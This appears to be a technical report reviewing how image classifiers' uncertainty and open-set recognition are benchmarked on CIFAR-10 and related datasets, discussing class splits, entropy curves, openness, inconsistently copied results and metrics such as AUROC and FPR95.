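In *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Louizos and Welling added a test in which the known and unknown images come from the same dataset. They trained on the airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer of CIFAR-10 and held out the other five classes. This is a split-class protocol. All ten classes have the same image size and source, so a network can't recognise the held-out half by its file format or by a general difference in style. A cross-dataset protocol takes the unknown images from another dataset, and these can look very different from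 the known ones, as letters do from digits or house numbers do from photographs of animals.

The purpose of the test was to evaluate a new kind of Bayesian neural network. An ordinary network has one value for each weight, whereas a Bayesian network has a probability distribution over values and averages the predictions from many random draws. Louizos and Welling used normalizing flows, which are chains of invertible functions, to give this distribution a more flexible shape. They compared the result with five other methods:

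- a single network with weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights
- Monte Carlo dropout
- a deep ensemble of five networks
- two simpler Bayesian networks that treat the weights as independent, one with a Gaussian prior and one with a log-uniform prior

All of them used a version of LeNet, an early image classifier design, enlarged to 192 filters in each convolutional layer and 1,000 units in the fully connected layer.

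Louizos and Welling also ran the letter test, and dropout did better than deep ensembles, the reverse of the 2016 result. They suspected that ensembles need more tuning on LeNet. The dropout rate may also have contributed. They switched off half the units at each pass, while Lakshminarayanan and colleagues switched off a tenth. The variance of a unit that is off with probability π is π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a rate of one half and 0.09 at a rate of one tenth. More variance makes the passes disagree more, so dropout can look cautious or overconfident depending on the rate chosen.

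### How to read the entropy curve

Instead of a histogram, Louizos and Welling plotted the cumulative distribution of the entropy for the held-out images. The horizontal axis is an entropy h, and the height of the curve is the share of images with that entropy or less:

F(h) = (held-out images with entropy ≤ h) / (all held-out images)

The classifier's prediction that the truck was an automobile, with 93.4% probability, had an entropy of 0.30. If the curve's height is 30% at that entropy, then 30% of the held-out images got predictions with an entropy of 0.30 or less, making them at least as confident as that one. A curve that is low on the left therefore means few confident predictions.

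If a network gave every held-out image a uniform prediction, its curve would stay at zero until the maximum of 1.61 and then jump to one. An extremely overconfident network's curve would jump to one at the left edge. Louizos and Welling therefore prefer curves closer to the bottom right corner.

The area under the curve has a simple interpretation:

area under the curve = log K − average entropy

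The left end of the curve can be more informative than the average, because two curves with the same area can differ at low entropies, where a user would accept the prediction. Suppose one network has an entropy of 0.8 on every held-out image, and another has 0 on half of them and 1.6 on the rest. Both average 0.8, but a user who accepts predictions with an entropy below 0.3 would accept none of the first network's predictions on these images and half of the second's.

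### What Louizos and Welling found

On test images of the five known classes, dropout and normalizing flows had the lowest error, at 16%. The ensemble had an error of 21%, the simpler Bayesian networks 22% and 23%, and the network with weight decay 24%.

On the held-out classes, the network with weight decay was the most overconfident. The ensemble and dropout had similar curves, and so did the Bayesian networks, whichever prior they used. Louizos and Welling concluded that normalizing flows gave the best trade-off between uncertainty on the held-out classes and accuracy on the known ones.

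This result is weaker than the one with letters, where normalizing flows clearly had the best curve. On CIFAR-10, their advantage over the simpler Bayesian networks is mainly in accuracy, and they had the same error as dropout. The ensemble could probably have done better. It was less accurate than a single network with dropout, whereas on ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had reduced the error from 22.2% to 18.7% by going from one network to ten.

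### The same numbers for the opposite half

A year later, Sensoy and colleagues used the same design to test evidential networks. They describe the known classes as "the first five categories" and list dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They held out airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer, which reverses the earlier split. Their description conflicts with the usual alphabetical order of the CIFAR-10 classes, in which the first five are airplane to deer. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) follows the usual order in its description of the dataset.

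The accuracies for the six older methods are nevertheless exactly 100 minus the errors from 2017:

| Method | Error in Louizos and Welling | Accuracy in Sensoy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 24% | 76% |
| Dropout | 16% | 84% |
| Deep ensemble | 21% | 79% |
| Bayesian, Gaussian prior | 22% | 78% |
| Bayesian, log-uniform prior | 23% | 77% |
| Normalizing flows | 16% | 84% |
| Evidential network | – | 83% |

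The MNIST accuracies of the six older methods also match to a tenth of a percentage point. In describing the MNIST experiment, Sensoy and colleagues write that they also trained the other methods on the same architecture, but this doesn't establish where the printed accuracies came from.

Sensoy and colleagues may simply have swapped the two lists of classes in the text. If so, the evidential network learned the same five classes as the older methods, and the comparison is fair in this respect whether they copied the old accuracies or reproduced them. Only the description of the experiment would need correcting.

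Alternatively, the class lists may be right and the six accuracies copied from the earlier experiment. The table would then compare an evidential network that learned dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks with older networks that learned the other five classes. Accuracies of 83% and 84% on different halves would not show which method is more accurate, because one half may be harder. The entropy curves would still be comparable if Sensoy and colleagues had retrained the older methods to draw them. If they had copied those curves too, the evidential network and the older methods would have been tested on different held-out images.

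It is also possible that they retrained everything on the reversed split and happened to get the same accuracies, in which case the table and the curves would both be fair. But all six accuracies would have to match to the nearest percentage point, on classes that may not be equally difficult. Training the weight-decay network on each half would take little compute and would show whether 76% accuracy is plausible for both.

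The answer matters more for the curves than for the accuracies, since Sensoy and colleagues claim no advantage in accuracy. Their main result is that the evidential network's predictions were much more uncertain on the held-out classes than those of the other methods. To treat all seven methods equally, they measured uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities rather than by the evidential network's own uncertainty u.

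### One split out of 252

There are 252 ways to choose five known classes out of ten. Both papers used the same one, which divides the alphabetical list of classes between deer and dog. The five held-out classes have 5,000 test images in total, enough to measure the entropy curve for that split precisely. More images of the same classes wouldn't show how the methods would rank on another split.

The alphabetical split happens to be a difficult one because it separates three pairs of obviously similar classes, namely cat and dog, deer and horse, and automobile and truck. Only 48 of the 252 possible splits separate all three pairs, and 24 separate none. On those 24, every method might perform considerably better, or the methods might rank differently.

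Training labels affect how hard it is to detect new classes that closely resemble the known ones, as *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) shows with dogs. The experiment compared training with a separate class for each breed to training with a single "dog" class alongside 99 classes of other things. With the single class, the AUROC for detecting new breeds fell to around 50% for every method, which is no better than guessing. The same networks came close to 80% when the unknown images showed new kinds of object. Networks trained on breed labels learned features that tell breeds apart, and the features of new breeds often fell between those of the known ones.

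For the CIFAR-10 split, this suggests that how hard it is to recognize a truck as unknown depends on the other known classes as well as on automobiles. A network that only has to separate automobiles from airplanes, birds, cats and deer can rely on wheels. It would need finer features if it were also trained on buses and vans, and those features might help distinguish trucks from the known classes.

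Holding out a single class is a milder version of the same test. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) holds out only trucks and trains a classifier on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. The classifier was rarely overconfident in a wrong class, but the paper's examples include a truck that it mislabelled with high confidence. A second model, which estimates how likely a picture and its predicted label are to occur together, gave this truck a much lower likelihood than confident, correct predictions. This is encouraging, but one example doesn't show how often the second model would detect such errors.

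The networks of 2017 and 2018 were also inaccurate by present standards. They correctly classified between 76% and 84% of images from the five known classes, where guessing gives 20%. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) reports 96.1% for a deep ensemble on all ten classes. A network that mislabels one known image in five should be uncertain about many known images, so its uncertainty about images from the held-out classes is less distinctive. The ranking of the methods on such networks is therefore weak evidence of their ranking on accurate ones.

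### A network that is unsure of everything

A more basic fault is that the entropy curve includes only held-out images. A network that gives every image a nearly uniform prediction would have an excellent curve, even though its uncertainty doesn't distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

Both papers reported accuracy alongside the curve, but this is only a partial safeguard. Dividing the truck's logits of 5, 2, 0.5, 0 and −1 by ten lowers the probability of automobile from 93.4% to 28.3% and raises the entropy from 0.30 to 1.59, just short of the maximum. Because the predicted label stays the same, doing this for every picture leaves accuracy unchanged, yet it moves the curve almost into the bottom right corner.

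Carlotti and colleagues provide a real example. Their method estimates how common pictures like the new one are in the training data, and multiplies this density by the class probabilities and by the number of training images to get the evidence for each class. Unusual pictures should therefore get little evidence and a nearly uniform prediction. To evaluate the predictions, they use the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and a target:

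Brier score = (p₁ − t₁)² + … + (p_K − t_K)²

For a known image, the target t is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. For an unknown image, t is 1/K for every class. Lower scores are better.

They trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, used CIFAR-100 as unknown, and then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The full version and the version without the number of training images compare as follows:

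| | Full version | Without the number of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known classes | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Brier score on known classes | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Brier score on unknown classes | 0.33 | 0.0004 |
| AUROC | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The second version is extremely unsure about known images as well as unknown ones, and its score on the unknown ones is nearly perfect. A uniform prediction over ten classes has a Brier score of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90 on a known image, and this version's score isn't far below that. Its AUROC is the same as the full version's, so it is no better at telling known images from unknown ones. When Carlotti and colleagues removed the classifier instead, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing, and the Brier score on unknown images was zero to four decimal places.

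The original evidential method shows the same pattern in Carlotti and colleagues' main comparison. It had the best Brier score on CIFAR-100, 0.10 against 0.52 for a deep ensemble, but an AUROC of only 75.9% against the ensemble's 90.7%. They attribute the good Brier score to uninformative uniform predictions. The comparison doesn't settle whether the 2018 result holds, because the method's accuracy averaged 75% with a standard deviation of 15 points over four runs, so some runs probably went badly wrong. It does show that a network that has learned little can still get good scores on unknown images.

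The remedy is to include the known images, as the deep ensembles paper had already done with its two rows of histograms. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) also plots the entropy of both groups and states that a good model should have low entropy on many known images. It also reports AUROC and the false positive rate, which is the share of unknown images accepted as known when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. On the five-and-five split, a second curve for test images of the known classes would have shown whether the network was unsure of everything.

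### Is a uniform prediction right for a truck?

The preference for the bottom right corner assumes that a uniform prediction is ideal for a held-out image. In 2015, Bendale and Boult described the underlying hope that an unknown input would get a low probability for every class, so that a threshold could reject it. The uniform prediction that Louizos and Welling treat as ideal is the closest softmax can come to this.

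A reasonable argument for a uniform prediction is that it minimizes squared error when none of the five labels is right. The target can then be treated as zero for every class, which makes the squared error p₁² + … + p₅². Since the probabilities must sum to one, the error is smallest when each is 20%, which gives 0.20. The prediction of 93.4% automobile has an error of 0.88.

The argument treats all wrong labels as equally wrong. Calling a truck an automobile is usually a smaller mistake than calling it a bird, and the squared error can take this into account by giving each class its own cost c:

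c₁p₁² + … + c₅p₅²

The best probabilities are then proportional to 1/c. If each of the other four labels is four times as bad a mistake as automobile, the ideal prediction for the truck is 50% automobile and 12.5% for each of the others. Its entropy is 1.39, which is high but below the maximum of 1.61. These values of c are invented, and someone who needs to know whether a vehicle will fit under a bridge might choose very different ones. The ideal prediction depends on the use, and it is uniform only when all the mistakes are equally bad.

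*Logit-based Uncertainty Measure in Classification* (2021) tests for intermediate uncertainty by showing pickup trucks from CIFAR-100 to a network trained on CIFAR-10. According to the paper, a good measure should assign the trucks that the network classifies as automobiles more uncertainty than real CIFAR-10 automobiles, but less than CIFAR-100 images in general. This result would be a failure if the ideal were maximum uncertainty for every image from an untrained class.

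Some unseen classes resemble a trained class too closely for any classifier to meet the ideal of giving them uniform predictions. Of the letters, the networks in a deep ensemble agreed most on I, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note resembles the digit 1. In some typefaces the two have the same shape, so a classifier that gave uniform predictions for that shape would also be uncertain about many 1s.

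However, a user who only wants to keep trucks out does not care how sensible the wrong label is. A uniform prediction would be safer for that user than 50% automobile, which could pass a lenient threshold. This is a reason to want a separate score for unfamiliar pictures, which could reject the truck while the class probabilities still favour automobile. Entropy combines unfamiliarity and resemblance to known classes in one number, so the curve penalises a network for predicting that a truck is like an automobile, even if another of its outputs marks the truck as unfamiliar.

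Measured entropies have also not come close to the maximum. Chandorkar and Kharbanda (2024), in *Divergent Ensemble Networks*, repeated the test with digits and letters. The average top probability on letters was 68% for an ordinary ensemble and 75% for dropout. Uniform predictions would give 10%. The ensemble's average entropy was 0.67, less than a third of the maximum. Chandorkar and Kharbanda still describe the ensemble's higher uncertainty on letters as desirable, which is reasonable when comparing methods but does not show that the predictions are close to uniform.

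### The move to CIFAR-100 and SVHN

Research on evidential networks has since mostly replaced the split with cross-dataset tests. Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, train on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and use SVHN and CIFAR-100 as the unknown data, which they call the classical setting. Ni and colleagues, Carlotti and colleagues, *Courtroom Analogy* and *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) do the same. Research on Bayesian networks has also moved to cross-dataset tests. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) uses CIFAR-10 as the known data with SVHN as the unknown, and MNIST as the known data with letters, clothing and two other sets of written characters as the unknown. It shows histograms for both known and unknown images.

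The five-and-five split is still used, but mainly for other purposes. *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (2025) treats the first five classes as seen and the last five as unseen, but it includes unlabelled images of the unseen classes in the training data to test whether they harm learning. Because the network trains on these images, it can't be used to test how networks respond to new classes. *Open Horizons* (2025) does hold out CIFAR-10 classes to test for rejection, but it uses six known classes and four unknown ones.

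Training on all ten classes lets researchers compare a network's accuracy with that of other CIFAR-10 classifiers and share trained networks. Paplhám and colleagues took most of their networks from an existing benchmark. A shared protocol also makes it easier to reuse old results openly. Yoon and Kim state that their CIFAR-10 figures for older methods come from earlier papers, which avoids the kind of confusion that the two opposite halves caused.

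However, figures from different papers aren't interchangeable, even when the papers use the same datasets. Yoon and Kim report 83.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the original evidential method, while Carlotti and colleagues, who used a different and larger type of network, report 75.4%.

The change also makes part of the test easier. The house numbers in SVHN are not closely related to any CIFAR-10 class, and the images differ from CIFAR-10's photographs in more than their class. In the experiments of Carlotti and colleagues, a deep ensemble reached an AUROC of 96.3% on SVHN and 90.7% on CIFAR-100. Their own method was best on SVHN and the ensemble was best on CIFAR-100, both by small margins.

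CIFAR-100 has the same problem, because some of its classes are closely related to those in CIFAR-10. *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks* (2018) needed images that shared no concepts with CIFAR-10, so it excluded five of CIFAR-100's groups of classes: both groups of vehicles, small mammals, medium-sized mammals and large carnivores. This removed 25 of the 100 classes. Tests that use all of CIFAR-100 keep those classes, so a classifier that has learned CIFAR-10's automobiles and big trucks has to signal uncertainty about a pickup truck.

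## The six-known, four-unknown protocol of open-set recognition

The five-and-five split tested every method on a single choice of CIFAR-10 classes, and its entropy curves covered only the held-out images. A protocol from open-set recognition avoids both problems. Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, established it to test a method of their own, and researchers still use it. On CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

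1. Draw six of the ten classes at random. These are the known classes, and the other four are held out.
2. Train a classifier on the 30,000 training images of the six known classes.
3. Run it on all 10,000 test images, of which 6,000 show known classes and 4,000 show unknown ones.
4. Calculate closed-set accuracy, which is the share of the 6,000 known images that get the right label when the classifier may not reject any.
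5. Calculate AUROC from the confidence scores of all 10,000 images.
6. Repeat the whole procedure for five random partitions of the classes, and report the mean and standard deviation of both measures.

A network that assigns every image the same uncertainty gets an AUROC of 50%, so it can't do well on this measure, though it could on the entropy curve.

### Why there are two measures

One could instead treat "unknown" as a seventh class and report the share of all 10,000 images classified correctly. Neal and colleagues decided against such combined measures, whose results depend on arbitrary settings as well as on the model. They call these settings "calibration parameters", meaning choices such as the rejection threshold, not the agreement between confidence and accuracy.

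An invented example shows the problem. Suppose a classifier labels every known image it accepts correctly, and a user tries two thresholds:

| Threshold | Known images accepted | Unknown images rejected | Combined accuracy with 4,000 unknown images | Combined accuracy with 400 unknown images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 40% | 73% | 92% |
| High | 80% | 70% | 76% | 79% |

With the same network and scores, the high threshold is slightly better when unknown images are common and much worse when they are rare. Neal and colleagues point out that one doesn't know at training time how common unknown images will be. AUROC depends on neither the threshold nor the proportion of unknown images.

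Separate measures also make it easier to see what a method has changed. OpenMax and a threshold on the top softmax probability use the same network, so Neal and colleagues report the same closed-set accuracy for both (80.1% on CIFAR-10), and any difference between them is in detecting unknown classes.

### Counterfactual images

Neal and colleagues wanted to test a method that makes its own unknown images for training. One network, the encoder E, compresses a picture x into a list of numbers called a code, and another, the generator G, turns a code back into a picture. A third network learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, which pushes the generator to make realistic pictures.

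The method starts from the code of a training picture and searches for a code v that minimises

‖v − E(x)‖² + log(1 + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

where z₁ to z_K are the logits that an ordinary classifier gives to the generated picture G(v). The first term keeps the new picture close to the original. The second is the negative log probability of an extra "unknown" class with a logit of zero, so it shrinks when all the known logits fall. For the truck with logits of 5, 2, 0.5, 0 and −1, it is 5.07. If every logit were five points lower, it would be 0.73.

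The result is a counterfactual image, such as a picture that resembles a cat but that the classifier no longer confidently assigns to any known class. Neal and colleagues generated 6,400 of these images, labelled them all "unknown" and trained a new classifier with seven classes. They decided whether to reject a picture using the probability of "unknown" minus the highest known-class probability.

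The search treats a picture with low logits as belonging to no known class, which Neal and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. Some of the 6,400 images may show unusual cats, and training on them would teach the classifier to reject cats.

### What five partitions can show

Neal and colleagues compared their method with three others. One was their own version of Generative OpenMax, which adds generated images to the training of OpenMax. The AUROC figures, in percent, were:

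| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 67.7 ± 3.8 | 88.6 ± 1.4 | 97.8 ± 0.6 |
| OpenMax | 69.5 ± 4.4 | 89.4 ± 1.3 | 98.1 ± 0.5 |
| Generative OpenMax | 67.5 ± 4.4 | 89.6 ± 1.7 | 98.4 ± 0.5 |
| Counterfactual images | 69.9 ± 3.8 | 91.0 ± 1.0 | 98.8 ± 0.4 |

On CIFAR-10, counterfactual images had the highest average AUROC, 2.2 points above the softmax threshold and 0.4 points above OpenMax. The standard deviations over the five partitions, shown after the ± signs, are larger than these gaps. Five values with a standard deviation of 3.8 must span almost 7 points. A single method's AUROC therefore varied much more between partitions than the average AUROC varied between methods.

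Little of this spread comes from the choice of test images. With 6,000 known and 4,000 unknown images and an AUROC near 68%, the sampling error is about half a point by a standard approximation. Most of the spread must come from the choice of classes and chance differences between training runs.

The standard error of an average over five partitions is the standard deviation divided by √5, which is 1.7 points for both the softmax threshold and counterfactual images. If the two averages are independent, the standard error of their difference is 2.4 points. The difference of 2.2 points is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to chance. The 0.4-point lead of counterfactual images over OpenMax is even weaker evidence.

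This calculation is too pessimistic if every method was run on the same five partitions, because a difficult partition would then lower all the scores together. The right comparison would be the difference between two methods' scores on each partition, but the published averages and standard deviations don't include these differences. Even with them, five partitions would be few, because if two methods were equally good, one would still win on all five about 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵).

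The evidence is stronger on digits. Counterfactual images beat the softmax threshold by 2.4 points on SVHN and 1.0 on MNIST, and both gaps are about three times their standard errors.

CIFAR-10 partitions vary so much in difficulty partly because only some split similar classes between known and unknown. There are 210 ways to choose six known classes out of ten. In 32 of them, cat and dog, deer and horse, and automobile and truck are all split. In 22, none of these pairs is. More than 40% of random samples of five partitions would include none of the 32, so one paper's five partitions can easily be harder than another's.

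### Vehicles against animals

MNIST and SVHN have ten classes each, so the six-and-four procedure works on them unchanged. Neal and colleagues also introduced three tests with many more unknown classes than known ones:

- CIFAR+10 has four known classes from CIFAR-10 and ten unknown classes from CIFAR-100.
- CIFAR+50 has four known classes from CIFAR-10 and fifty unknown classes from CIFAR-100.
- TinyImageNet has 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones.

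For CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, Neal and colleagues took the known classes only from non-animal categories and the unknown classes only from animals, to avoid overlap. CIFAR-10 has four non-animal classes (airplane, automobile, ship and truck), so the known classes are the same in every partition and only the unknown ones can change.

In CIFAR+50, even the unknown classes can hardly vary between partitions. CIFAR-100 has 45 classes of animals, or 50 if its five classes of people count, so a test with fifty animal classes must use them all. The five partitions would then contain the same classes, which may be why *Class Anchor Clustering* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) reports a standard deviation of 0.0 on CIFAR+50 for its own method and two others.

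Later papers differ in how they describe these tests. Miller and colleagues keep the rule about animals. Vaze and colleagues give bicycle as an example of an unknown class in CIFAR+10. *LoD* (2025) and *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) both describe the four known classes as randomly selected from CIFAR-10. The latter also trains on other CIFAR-100 classes as examples of the unknown.

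These differences matter because two tests of different difficulty could both be called CIFAR+10. A fox may be hard to reject for a network trained on cats and dogs but should be easier for one trained only on vehicles.

### Openness counts classes but ignores similarity

Papers often describe the difficulty of these tests by their openness, a measure that Scheirer and colleagues introduced in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). If K is the number of known classes and N is the total number of classes at test time, then:

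openness = 1 − √(2K/(K + N))

With six known classes out of ten, the fraction is 12/16 and its square root is 0.866, so openness is 13.4%. Openness is zero with no unknown classes and approaches 100% as the number of unknown classes grows. For the other tests, the fractions are 8/18, 8/58 and 40/220.

Neal and colleagues used a simpler formula, 1 − √(K/N), although they cite the same paper by Scheirer. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, use it too. It gives higher values for the same tests, so a paper that reports an openness of 22.5% for CIFAR-10 isn't using a more open test than one that reports 13.4%. The table sets both versions beside the AUROC of the softmax threshold in 2018:

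| Test | Known | Unknown | Openness | Openness, simpler formula | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33.3% | 46.5% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 62.9% | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57.4% | 68.4% | 57.7% |

AUROC was 14 points higher on CIFAR+10 than on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR+10 is much more open and higher openness is supposed to mean a harder test. This is probably because CIFAR+10 requires telling animals from vehicles, which is easy, whereas the CIFAR-10 partitions often require a network trained on cats to reject dogs. Going from 10 to 50 unknown classes raised openness by almost 30 points but lowered AUROC by only 1.1 points.

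Miller and colleagues note that visual similarity between known and unknown classes also affects difficulty. Openness can't reflect this similarity because its formula contains only the numbers of classes. All 210 ways of splitting CIFAR-10 into six known and four unknown classes have an openness of 13.4%, whether or not they separate cats from dogs.

In *Open-Set Recognition: Modular Framework Expansion and Benchmarking*, a master's project at the University of Zurich, Qin and Zhao (2025) tested the effect of similarity between known and unknown classes while holding openness fixed. They trained a network on the four CIFAR-10 vehicle classes and tested it on two groups of ten unknown classes, so openness was 33.3% both times. With the energy score, AUROC was 85.1% when the unknown classes were flowers, fruit and vegetables, but only 66.0% when they were other vehicles and machines, such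 as buses, pickup trucks and tractors.

The gap disappeared when Qin and Zhao trained on the six animal classes instead. AUROC was 75.2% for small mammals and large carnivores, and 74.8% for furniture and kitchen utensils. The similarity people see between classes is therefore an imperfect guide to which ones a network will confuse. This network was also less accurate than the one trained on vehicles, labelling 80% of known images correctly compared with 91%, so it may have assigned low confidence to many images of known animals.

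Vaze and colleagues compared the two influences on a larger scale, with the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known classes. Choosing 1,000 unknown classes closer in meaning to the known ones lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, with openness unchanged at 18.4%. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown classes raised openness to 59.2% but lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

The number of known classes can affect AUROC even when openness stays the same. Miller and colleagues trained networks on between 10 and 50 TinyImageNet classes and always used as many unknown classes as known ones, which fixes openness at 18.4%. AUROC still fell as the number of classes grew.

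### One benchmark name, several tests

Many papers copy earlier results into their tables instead of rerunning the methods. The comparison is fair only if the earlier experiments used comparable partitions, networks and training, and often they didn't.

Vaze and colleagues took their partitions from ARPL, an earlier method. *Beyond the Simplex* (2026) uses Miller and colleagues' partitions for CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50. *Open Horizons* uses only one partition, in which the first six CIFAR-10 classes are known. That partition separates deer from horses and automobiles from trucks but keeps cats and dogs together.

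The choice of partition still affects results, though less than it did with the weaker training of 2018. Vaze and colleagues ran four methods on five partitions and found standard deviations in AUROC of 1.3 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, the standard deviations were 1.4 to 3.0 points for AUROC but 3.3 to 5.4 points for closed-set accuracy. A draw of 20 classes from 200 may include several dog breeds or none, which can change how hard the known classes are to tell apart.

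Copied results can differ by far more than this. C2AE tries to reconstruct each picture and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an unknown class. Miller and colleagues list its AUROC on CIFAR-10 as 71.1%, while Vaze and colleagues list 89.5%. On TinyImageNet, they list 58.1% and 74.8%, respectively. Different partitions might explain some of the gap, but given the standard deviations above, they probably don't explain all 18 points on CIFAR-10.

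The type of network can matter as much as the method. For RPL, a method that represents what each class is not, Vaze and colleagues list an AUROC on CIFAR+10 of 85.6% with the small network that Neal and colleagues used and 97.6% with a larger one. Kundu, Patil and Jaja (2025), in *Boosting Open Set Recognition Performance through Modulated Representation Learning*, complain that several recent papers use different networks, which makes their methods harder to compare.

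There are probably copying errors too. For a method called PROSER, Vaze and colleagues give 85.3% on CIFAR+50, while Bahavan and colleagues give 95.3%. Both give 96.0% on CIFAR+10, and scores on the two tests are usually close, so 95.3% looks more plausible.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The highest scores of 2025 leave little room for improvement on the CIFAR tests. The table gives AUROC in percent:

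| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold, Neal and colleagues | 67.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| Maximum logit, Vaze and colleagues | 93.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| SpHOR, Bahavan and colleagues | 94.5 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| ConOSR with a temperature schedule, Kundu and colleagues | 94.5 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 83.6 |

Most of the improvement since 2018 came from training an ordinary classifier better. Vaze and colleagues found that, according to the published code, Neal and colleagues had trained their networks for only 30 passes through the data. The 2018 baseline was therefore far below what the same kind of network could achieve, yet Bahavan and colleagues still include its figures in their comparison.

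The gains since then are small. SpHOR trains a network to give each known class its own direction in feature space, and blends images from different classes to imitate ambiguous ones. It beats the maximum logit of Vaze and colleagues by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on TinyImageNet. These gaps are smaller than the usual standard deviations, so they are hard to interpret without results for each partition.

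Kundu and colleagues divide the logits by a number called the temperature, which they vary on a schedule during training. They added this schedule to ConOSR, an existing method that pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. AUROC rose by 0.23 points on TinyImageNet and 0.07 on CIFAR+10, and fell by 0.03 on each of the other two CIFAR tests. In another comparison on CIFAR+10, they report 98.25% (standard deviation 0.27) without the schedule and 98.28% (standard deviation 0.40) with it. They acknowledge that their method helps less when there are few known classes, as in all three CIFAR tests.

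Vaze and colleagues' table already included two CIFAR-10 scores higher than either 2025 result, 95.0% for OpenHybrid and 95.3% for CGDL. Both methods model how the features of known images are distributed. But CGDL uses a different type of network, and OpenHybrid did much worse than its published result when Vaze and colleagues trained it themselves, probably because they trained it for a tenth as long and in smaller batches.

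AUROCs can also be much lower in recent work. *TriScore* (2026) combines the energy score with two checks of how stable a prediction is, and applies the combined score to already trained networks. On a CIFAR-10 test with six known classes, it reports an AUROC of 84.7% for the maximum logit, 9 points lower than Vaze and colleagues got with the same score. The difference must come from the networks, their training or the partitions. TriScore's own method averaged 83.5% over this test and three similar ones, slightly below the nearest-neighbour score at 84.9%.

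Even the ranking of two simple scores can differ between papers. Vaze and colleagues found that the maximum logit beat MSP on CIFAR-10, by 93.6% to 90.1%. *TriScore* reports that MSP did better on CIFAR-10, by 85.5% to 84.7%, but that the maximum logit did better on MNIST and TinyImageNet. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the known CIFAR-10 images, MSP also accepted 70% of the unknown ones.

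## Measures that compare known and unknown classes

A test with unknown classes produces thousands of confidence scores, which researchers summarise in several ways. To see how these summaries differ, suppose a classifier gives four images of known classes the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and three images of unknown classes the scores 0.85, 0.55 and 0.40.

### Measures of separation

There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to pair a known image with an unknown one. The known image has the higher score in ten of them, so AUROC is 10/12, or 83%. In the other two, the unknown image at 0.85 scores higher than the known images at 0.80 and 0.60. AUROC measures how well the scores rank known images above unknown ones across the whole range, but it doesn't show where in that range the mistakes lie.

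FPR95 is the share of unknown images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known images. With only four known images, the threshold must accept all of them, so it is 0.60, the lowest known score. One of the three unknown images also passes, so FPR95 is 33%. FPR95 measures performance at a single strict threshold, which depends on the few known images with the lowest scores. If the last known image had scored 0.50 instead of 0.60, FPR95 would double to 67%, while AUROC would fall only to 9/12.

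Some papers use the name FPR95 for a different quantity. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and *What Information Matters?* (2026) define it as the share of known images rejected when the threshold rejects 95% of unknown ones. In the toy test, rejecting all three unknown images also means rejecting the known images with scores of 0.80 and 0.60, which gives 50%. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same definition as this report. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports the share of unknown images detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is 100% minus FPR95 as this report defines it.

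AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. When the goal is to find unknown images, precision is the share of flagged images that are unknown, and recall is the share of unknown images that the detector flags. The detector flags images in order from the lowest score, so it finds the unknown images at 0.40 and 0.55 without a false alarm. To reach the one at 0.85, it must also flag two known images, so precision drops to 3/5. A common way to calculate AUPR is to average the precision at each unknown image found, which gives (1 + 1 + 3/5)/3 = 87%. Treating known images as the ones to find gives 89%, so a paper has to state which version it uses.

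AUPR is high for detectors whose alarms are mostly right, but a detector with a high AUPR can still perform poorly at the threshold a user needs. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) shows this with algorithms from an advertising competition. At almost every level of recall, the algorithm with the largest AUPR was not the best.

### When unknown images are rare

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common unknown images are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 30% and receives 10,000 images:

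| | Half are unknown | 1% are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown images flagged | 3,500 of 5,000 | 70 of 100 |
| Known images flagged | 250 of 5,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 93% | 12% |

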